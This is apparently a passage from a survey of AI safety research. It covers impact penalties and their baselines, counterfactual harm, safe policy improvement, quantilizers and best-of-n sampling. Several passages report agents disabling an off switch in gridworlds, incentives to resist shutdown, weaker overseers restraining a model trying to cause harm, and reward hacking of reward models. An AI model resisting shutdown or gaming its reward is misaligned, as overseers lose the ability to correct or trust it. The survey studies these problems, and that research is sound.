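Turner and colleagues tested versions of their method in five gridworlds, each with one tempting mistake. The table shows which agents avoided it:

| Penalty | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a person's pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
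| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern for interference and offsetting in their own gridworlds, where both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline. The off-switch results are less consistent. With the starting state as the reference, agents disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' experiment but not in Krakovna and colleagues'. Since researchers built these worlds to expose particular mistakes, success in them shows only that a design avoids those mistakes.

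The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be set correctly. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal, and if λ is small, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe for a powerful AI, because a designer might lower λ in a million small steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step might take it straight to dangerous behaviour.

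*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced larger test worlds and noted that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them at that scale. The worlds are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns and can easily destroy fragile green ones while doing so.

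Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network that had learned from 100,000 steps of random exploration. To score side effects, they compared the green patterns at the end of each episode with those that would have existed if the world had evolved without the agent. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

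| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns in a static world | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The method clearly reduces side effects, but the size of the reduction varies widely, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same levels they had trained in. They also could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, whereas more goals had helped in the small gridworlds.

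They also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the second and third tasks, this penalty prevented more side effects than their own method, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth, where the world changes by itself, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

Doing nothing is a reasonable model of harmlessness for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that under the stepwise baseline, this agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. By the same logic, the agent would not be penalized for crashing. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent would even be penalized for steering, because steering leaves more options open than crashing does.

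Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. This is true if inaction means that the agent is in control and does nothing, because the car then crashes. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on, so the human would have kept driving. The human driver is a much better reference, but the agent then has to predict how people would have behaved without it, which takes more than a simulation of the car and the road.

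People also respond to an agent that does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again, so the reference world would soon contain a running AI. They propose sealing the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it is on. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions, not its presence. This would not work for a car, because the passengers would notice an idle driver and grab the wheel.

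Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but say that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. A car that only follows the road will hit a pedestrian who steps onto it, so the designer has to add rules for pedestrians, junctions and fallen trees. Writing each rule requires knowing what safe driving is, and a designer who could finish the list could use it to drive the car. An unfinished list might still be useful, since following the road is a far better reference than letting go of the wheel. In the comments on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to use as the default.

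Researchers also disagree about whether the reference has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should be. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say the reference represents what happens by default, and its purpose is to exclude outcomes the agent did not cause. A death that would have happened even if nobody had deployed the agent is not part of the agent's impact. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it gives no assurance that an agent close to the default is safe. It also works poorly once the agent has taken control of a car, because a crash is then the default only because the agent is driving.

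### Offsetting and delayed effects

Krakovna argues that the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but ignores some delayed effects. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over and break a vase in the house if the door stays open. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door would stay open if the agent then did nothing. A moment later, the open door is part of the reference state, so closing it doesn't reduce the penalty and the agent has no reason to do so. Under the inaction baseline, the door was never open and the vase stays intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

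Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but saving the vase was the point of the task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. The stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting. Krakovna would return to the inaction baseline and use the task reward to prevent the harmful kind. If the agent earns points at every step the vase is off the belt, instead of once for removing it, it stops earning them when it puts the vase back.

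Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

The replies to Krakovna raised a more basic question about how much information about human values an impact measure needs. Armstrong argued that a measure must distinguish a dead pedestrian from a pigeon that a car has startled into flight. Krakovna answered that measures based on options already do this, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman asked whether such a measure could settle a choice between driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna then agreed that researchers probably cannot avoid building in some information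 about human values. Turner thought this information might be unnecessary for preventing an AI from seizing power, which he considered the more important use of impact measures, but necessary for avoiding side effects in general. He noted that a vase on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's options.

Holtman's doubt seems justified. These formulas measure the agent's options, so a person's death counts only as far as it limits what the agent can do. Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant shows the same weakness in a simpler measure. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste released, an AI running the plant will prefer releasing a small amount of poison to releasing a larger amount of oxygen.

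### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper derives an impact measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. The agent's reward accounts for a hypothetical next task, which is to reach a randomly chosen goal state. Let N_i(s) be the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i from state s, and let γ be a discount factor just below 1. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to the average of γ^(N_i(s)) over all goals. If it breaks the vase, every goal that includes an intact vase becomes unreachable and adds nothing to the average.

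This version makes the agent take the sushi, since some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a second, imaginary agent that starts from the state s′ produced by doing nothing from the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a goal only when both have reached it, so each goal contributes

γ^max( N_i(s), N_i(s′) )

Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference world, goals that need the sushi add no extra reward, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The maximum is never smaller than N_i(s′), so no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing. This proves that the agent has no interference incentive if the environment is deterministic.

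In the gridworlds, an agent that computed the extra reward exactly interfered with the sushi once per episode, and adding the reference stopped this entirely. With a neural-network approximation, which is easier to scale up, adding the reference reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The approximation was less good at preventing side effects. In the hardest puzzle, it still caused about 1 per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

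Chance makes the reference harder to define. Suppose someone walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave that person alone in those cases, and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. Averaging over the two outcomes does not achieve this, so the agent has to know what would have happened on this occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but they do not know how to do this outside a simulator.

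For chaotic worlds, where even a small movement can eventually change the weather, Lindner and colleagues recommend the opposite approach of comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Any single future with the agent will differ greatly from any single future without it, so a penalty on that difference would discourage every action. Comparing probabilities can filter out accidental changes in the weather, but it can't be used to determine who broke the vase.

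### Corrigibility and language-model agents

Recent proposals use impact penalties as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) aims for agents that are corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact by preserving attainable utility, and doing its task. The objectives are weighted so that no gain in the task can justify a loss in a higher objective. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for human approval, leaves the switch intact and has no measured impact.

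In that game, Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world as it is, so the reference is the current state. This is harmless when only the agent changes the world, but in the sushi restaurant it would count the customer's meal as impact. Turner warned in the 2020 discussion that comparison with the current state also gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. Nayebi's ordering deals with this by placing deference to humans above the impact penalty, so the design's safety does not depend only on the choice of reference.

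Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, give each proposed action a score q_i. The method compares these scores with those of a cautious fallback action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

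U(s, a) − λ_t · Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. The designer does not have to guess the weight. After each action the method observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the outcome was, and updates the weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

α is the loss rate that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. Adding up T updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT). If the weight cannot rise above some ceiling, the excess over α shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

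In a modified version of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that was trying to cause harm. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games with ethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both cases.

The guarantee limits average loss, so it suits frequent small violations better than a single disaster. The weight can adjust only if someone observes the losses. The guarantee also requires a safe fallback, because a high enough weight makes the agent choose the fallback every time, and the weight stops rising only if the fallback keeps losses at or below α. Overman and Bayati suggest that designers could use the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm as the fallback, which is possible only where such a measure exists. If the agent were driving on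 a highway and its fallback were to do nothing, every crash would increase the weight and make the agent less likely to steer.

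## Counterfactual harm and the default action

An AI system often takes over decisions that somebody was already making, such as which drug a patient gets or which advertisement a visitor sees. The old way of deciding is then an obvious reference system, and users will want the new system to do no worse. They may mean no worse on average or for each person affected.

### No worse on average

Researchers call the average version "safe policy improvement". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a learning algorithm safe if it has at most a probability δ of proposing a policy whose expected score is below a chosen bound. In their experiments, the bound was an estimate of the old policy's score and δ was 5%.

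The algorithm learns from records of what happened under earlier policies. To estimate how a new policy would have scored, it gives more weight to episodes whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. It uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails the test, the old policy stays in place.

The risk of error grows when the algorithm runs repeatedly. The original paper put the chance of ever accepting a bad policy at no more than 2δ, regardless of the number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ for k rounds. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, though the actual risk may be lower.

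Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make the new policy copy the old one wherever data are thin. Suppose doctors have chosen among four treatments with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the records cover only two patients who got the fourth. The new policy still gives the fourth treatment 10% of the time, and moves the other 90% to whichever common treatment looks best. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

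ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(old policy) − ζ

where ρ is the expected total reward and ζ is a margin that depends on how much data the method requires before it departs from the old policy. A small margin requires a great deal. Take a gridworld with 25 squares and four moves, total rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95. Without the fallback, their formula requires about 8 million observations of every move in every square for a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence. A variant that can also drop rarely tried actions was safer in their experiments, but it loses the guarantee.

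The old policy is usually easy to obtain, since it is already in use. If it consists of human decisions that nobody wrote down as a rule, developers can estimate it from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves guarantees for that case. Developers usually assume that the old policy is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a separate safety guarantee by restricting the new policy to actions that are safe with high probability. This requires knowing which states are unsafe, so developers still need part of the list that comparison was meant to avoid.

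A system can also do better than its reference on average and still leave a particular person worse off. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but overlooks one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies. The family argues that a human would probably have found the tumour, while the hospital answers that using the system is the best policy. Safe policy improvement could confirm the hospital's claim, but it doesn't address whether a doctor would have found this patient's tumour.

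### Harm person by person

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a definition that addresses complaints like the family's. It compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, ā. If someone in circumstances x receives action a and has outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = E[ max( 0, U(ā, x, Y_ā) − U(a, x, y) ) | a, x, y ]

U is the person's utility, and Y_ā is the outcome they would have had under the default. Taking the maximum with zero counts only the cases where the default would have been better for them. Averaging over y gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Benefit has the same definition with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Safe policy improvement limits only this net figure, so large benefits to some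 people can offset harm to others.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Drug 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Whether a patient would survive untreated, respond to drug 1 or be allergic to drug 2 are independent of each other. Among 100 patients, the results are:

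| Treatment | Survivors among the 50 who would live untreated | Survivors among the 50 who would die untreated | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Drug 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for drug 1 and 0.1 for drug 2. Of every 100 patients, drug 2 kills 10 of the 50 who would have survived untreated. It also saves 10 more than drug 1 does of the 50 who would have died untreated, so the overall survival rate is the same for both drugs.

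An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the drugs, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour drug 1. Their agent reproduces this preference by maximising U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. It chooses drug 1 for any positive λ. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, would instead define harm by expected utility, which makes the two drugs equal. A patient who knows none of their own traits has an 80% chance of survival with either drug. The case for drug 1 depends on the view that killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

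Reducing harm can require only a small loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues studied a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, with a dose of zero as the default action. In this model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but average symptom improvement by only 2%.

Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever it earns. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the penalty also covers market swings that Alice would have faced anyway. An agent that penalises harm makes the trade if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her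 investment by 20, because the expected gain outweighs the penalty. The definition therefore restrains an agent only if its designers choose a suitable weight.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A randomised trial would find survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug, but these rates don't determine how much harm drug 2 does. Its harm is zero if everyone allergic to it would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they all would have lived. The figure of 0.1 depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of the ability to survive untreated.

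Calculating harm requires a causal model, which specifies how each person's traits and treatment together produce the outcome. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves more generally that, even if treatment is effectively random among similar people, data can determine the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible treatment's outcome. Harm does not have this form, because it depends on whether the *same* patient would live without treatment but die with it.

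Richens and colleagues use this gap to prove a theorem about agents that ignore counterfactuals. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. For any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent maximising that objective may cause needless harm, even if the agent is retrained after the change. Harm is needless if another action would have given the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and a user whose preferences depend on outcomes as well as actions.

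For example, suppose the designers deduct points for deaths under drug 2 so that the agent prefers drug 1. In a second population with the same survival rates, drug 1 kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, while drug 2 kills none of them. The agent still chooses drug 1 because its data look the same. An objective that always favours the default action must be an exception, because the default by definition causes no harm compared with itself.

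The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but does not show that one is likely. It also gives only limited support to counterfactual agents, because an agent that penalises harm would choose correctly in both populations only if it had the right causal model of each, and it cannot determine from survival rates which population it is in. Without a causal model, it could use an upper bound on the harm, but that bound is 0.2 for both drugs here, so it could not choose between them.

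Outsiders face a similar problem when inferring how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that the system's behaviour bounds these expectations but does not determine them.

### Hard cases for the default

The definition by Richens and colleagues is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues report two objections that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers very serious. The account seems to treat every failure to help as harm, and it does not count harm that something else would have caused anyway. Bradley concludes that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it.

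Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

The same choice of default arises in medicine. A patient with the disease gets no treatment and dies. If a passer-by failed to treat them, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. If a doctor whose guidelines required drug 1 failed to treat them, the harm is 0.6, the chance that the drug would have saved the patient. The difference comes entirely from the default, which depends on what we assume the agent owed the patient. Impact measures usually use doing nothing as the reference, which is suitable only for the passer-by.

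The basic formula misses harm that would have happened anyway. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the formula finds no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs even without Alice's theft. Richens and colleagues address this by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. They ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and hold fixed that Eve took nothing. Under that assumption, Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

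This remedy requires someone to choose which causal paths to count. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob because he is about to be tortured to death and she cannot save him. The two cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct harm in the first and the overall harm in the second. They argue that these are answers to different questions. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets people tailor the result. The objection matters especially for an AI agent, which has to calculate harm before it acts and would need a rule for choosing the paths.

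Suppose the guidelines require drug 2, and a patient given it dies of an allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default, then under the definition of counterfactual harm the doctor did no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a flaw in the definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless or morally right, and that the comparison here should be with no treatment.

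That reply is reasonable for someone judging a single case, but a badly chosen default can still mislead an agent. With drug 2 as the default, the expected harm of drug 2 is zero and that of drug 1 is 0.16, because 16% of patients would die on drug 1 but survive on drug 2. A harm-averse agent would then keep prescribing drug 2, which kills some people who need no treatment. The same problem arises when the default is an abusive custom. If a lender has always charged its customers a hidden fee, an AI system that keeps charging it does them no harm relative to that default.

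Sawant and Stensrud show that comparing treatments in pairs, without a fixed default, can lead to contradictions. In their example with three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. A single default prevents this cycle because each treatment then has one number for its harm. But changing the default can reverse the order, as in the example of the two drugs.

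### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues compare a person's situation with a default *utility*, d, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under this definition, one decides what caused an outcome by imagining a change to the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. The definition also counts the allergic patient as harmed, even if the doctor followed the guidelines.

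People can still disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default could include a tip, in which case the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the customer does not harm the waiter by leaving none.

Their account also separates harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. He is injured, but less severely than he would have been in the collision. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that he could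 have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to consider, and the definition does not settle that.

Richens and colleagues answer with a counterexample. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition still allows one to hold fixed that the other sharpshooter did not fire, and the officer's decision then counts as harm. This result is strange, although the same reasoning gives a sensible answer about Batman's heart attack.

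Measuring harm against a default utility can also miss harm that somebody else repairs. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve gives him the same amount, Bob ends up with what he had originally, so Alice's theft counts as harm only if the default is higher than that.

Replacing the default action with a default utility d removes much of the comparison with a reference system, because part of the test becomes an absolute standard for how well off a person should be. This helps with abusive customs, since d can be set at the utility the lender's customers would have without the hidden fee. But someone has to decide what people are entitled to in each situation, which is hard to do in advance for an agent with many tasks. Checking whether an action meets the definition can also take too much computation in models with many variables. Beckers and colleagues expect the models in real disputes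 to be small, while Richens and colleagues point out that even their own drug-dose model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

### Learning from data with a reference action

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents that make a series of decisions, such as adjusting a patient's treatment every month. Their harm rate is the probability that an action a gives a person a worse outcome than a reference action a′ would have given. The agent maximises the expected discounted total, over all steps, of the utility

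R(a) = Y(a) − β · Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a, x describes the patient's current state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer can fix the reference action in advance, for example by choosing the least aggressive treatment, or take it from an existing policy. The method first estimates the harm rate for each decision in the data and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes.

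To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its results. They also have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

Φ( (r(a′) − r(a)) / σ ), where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′

Here r is the average outcome of an action for patients in state x, σ_a and σ_a′ are the standard deviations, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation. Suppose a drug's average outcome is one point better than the reference's, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9. ρ cannot be determined from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values.

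They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs and one of these as the reference. With ρ set to 0, the results were:

| Policy | Expected outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment choices in the data | 3.35 | 38% |
| Maximising outcomes only | 6.06 | 27% |
| Penalty with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Penalty with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

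The penalty clearly lowers the estimated harm rate, but it also lowers the expected outcome by 12% to 16%. The test is less informative about how much the estimates depend on ρ. Li and colleagues also tried ρ values of 0.5 and 1, but they reported exactly the same harm rates for the two policies without a penalty, even though the formula makes those rates depend on ρ. They seem to have evaluated these two policies with a single value of ρ.

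Their method also counts harm only in the immediate outcome of each step. If a drug improves this month's result but damages the patient's health later, the damage worsens future outcomes but does not add to this month's harm rate. Next month, both the chosen treatment and the reference start from the damaged state, much as an open door becomes part of the reference state under a stepwise inaction baseline.

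Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under further assumptions, the learned policy's total harm comes close to that of the policy that is best under the penalised objective. That best policy may still harm many people if β is small, so the result does not limit harm itself. They note that a designer could instead cap the total harm rate, which is equivalent to choosing a suitable β. Always choosing the reference action would satisfy any cap, however badly that action treats the patients, because its harm rate is zero by definition.

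## Quantilizers and the trusted distribution over actions

An agent that is penalised for departing from a reference will still depart from it if the reward is large enough. In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a fixed limit on departure instead. The designer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take in the agent's place, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates what its designer wants, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Taylor called this agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its score.

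### The cost bound

Let R(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside keep their relative probabilities. Together they had a probability of only q, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. (If an action lies on the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) For every action, therefore,

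Q(a) ≤ R(a) / q

Now take any cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ R(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, and the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. This amounts to limiting max-divergence to ln(1/q).

The administrators in the earlier example delete all the backups on one day in a million. Suppose the agent that replaces them has free disk space as its proxy reward. Deleting the backups frees the most space, so an agent that maximises the reward does it every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random among the 1% of the administrators' days that free the most space. This group includes all the deletion days, so the quantilizer deletes the backups with a probability of one in 10,000 each day. On other days it compresses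 logs or removes old installation files. If the designer lowered q to one in a million to free more space, only the deletion days would remain, and the quantilizer would delete the backups every day, as the maximiser does.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this method is appealing because designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. MIRI explains that an agent that only has to reach some minimum score might do so by building a maximiser. The limit also covers this case, so a quantilizer would build one at most 1/q times as often as the people it is modelled on.

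Suppose designers know only that the cost is never negative and has a low average under the trusted distribution R. The entire cost might then lie in one action, and a strategy that makes that action 100 times as likely as R does would have 100 times R's expected cost. To guarantee a factor of at most 1/q, a strategy must therefore keep every action's probability at or below R(a)/q. Among the strategies that do this, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, because it gives the top-ranked actions all the probability that the limit allows. A strategy that sometimes takes an action people never take has no guarantee, since the cost of that action could be anything.

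The bound depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an agent's true performance into the proxy reward and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. A version of the bound holds as long as the implicit reward has an upper limit. Without that limit, some human actions may do great harm that other human actions make up for on average, and a quantilizer may select only the harmful ones. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

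### Keeping the best of n samples

Developers of language models use a simpler method with a similar bound, called best-of-n sampling. They draw n answers from a base model and keep the one that scores highest under a reward model, which is usually a second model trained to predict human judgements. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw, as is also true when this method is used to limit copying. The expected value of any non-negative measure of harm therefore also rises by at most a factor of n. With 100 samples, a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance in a single draw has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

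Under this limit, the quantilizer's actions rank slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99th for the best of 100 samples. But best-of-n doesn't require anyone to work out where the top 1% begins. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of the leading models use such methods widely in the later stages of training. They use them to get better answers, and the base model is not necessarily a distribution that anyone has reason to trust. If nobody knows how often the base model produces a disastrous answer, a limit of n times that rate gives little reassurance.

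The factor n also limits how much errors in the reward model can distort the selection. Squared error is never negative, so its average over the selected answers is at most n times its average over ordinary ones. If the typical error is ε on ordinary answers, it can grow to at most √n · ε on the selected ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a typical error of 0.05 could be wrong by as much as 0.5 on average about the best of 100 answers. With 400 answers, the limit reaches 1, which is already the largest possible error. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems the loss does grow at about this rate.

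Increasing n often improves answers at first and then makes them worse. When Huang and colleagues used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. A developer can therefore search for the best n, but needs true scores for a sample of answers. Huang and colleagues add that the best n may be impossible to know for a particular prompt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does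 not eliminate it.

In Huang and colleagues' own remedy, the developer limits the factor by which an answer can become more likely. This limit is set separately from the number of samples, n, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method rejects answers that score below a cut-off and favours the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it, whereas a quantilizer would treat all answers above the cut-off alike. In their experiments, performance hardly fell as n increased.

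### A distribution that is both safe and useful

A trusted distribution has to make disasters very rare and good actions common enough to find. Let r be the probability of a disaster under the trusted distribution and g the probability of an action good enough for the task. If q is much larger than g, most of the quantilizer's choices will not be good enough, even if the proxy reward ranks every good action at the top. A useful quantilizer therefore needs a q of about g or less, so the upper bound on its probability of disaster is at least about r/g.

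For the administrators, r is one in a million. If 1% of their days free enough disk space, the ceiling is one in 10,000. But the administrators' risk of deleting the backups does not fall when the agent's task gets harder. For a task at which people succeed once in ten million attempts, q would have to be so small that the ceiling would exceed 100%. Difficult tasks can have much lower success rates than that. If a design requires ten separate insights and people have each of them 1% of the time, g is 10⁻²⁰.

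Huang and colleagues prove a related limit for language models. Let C be the average factor by which a good policy raises the probability of its answers relative to the base model. For some reward functions, every selection method falls short of that policy by at least √C · ε/4, however many samples it draws. With a typical error ε of 0.05 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

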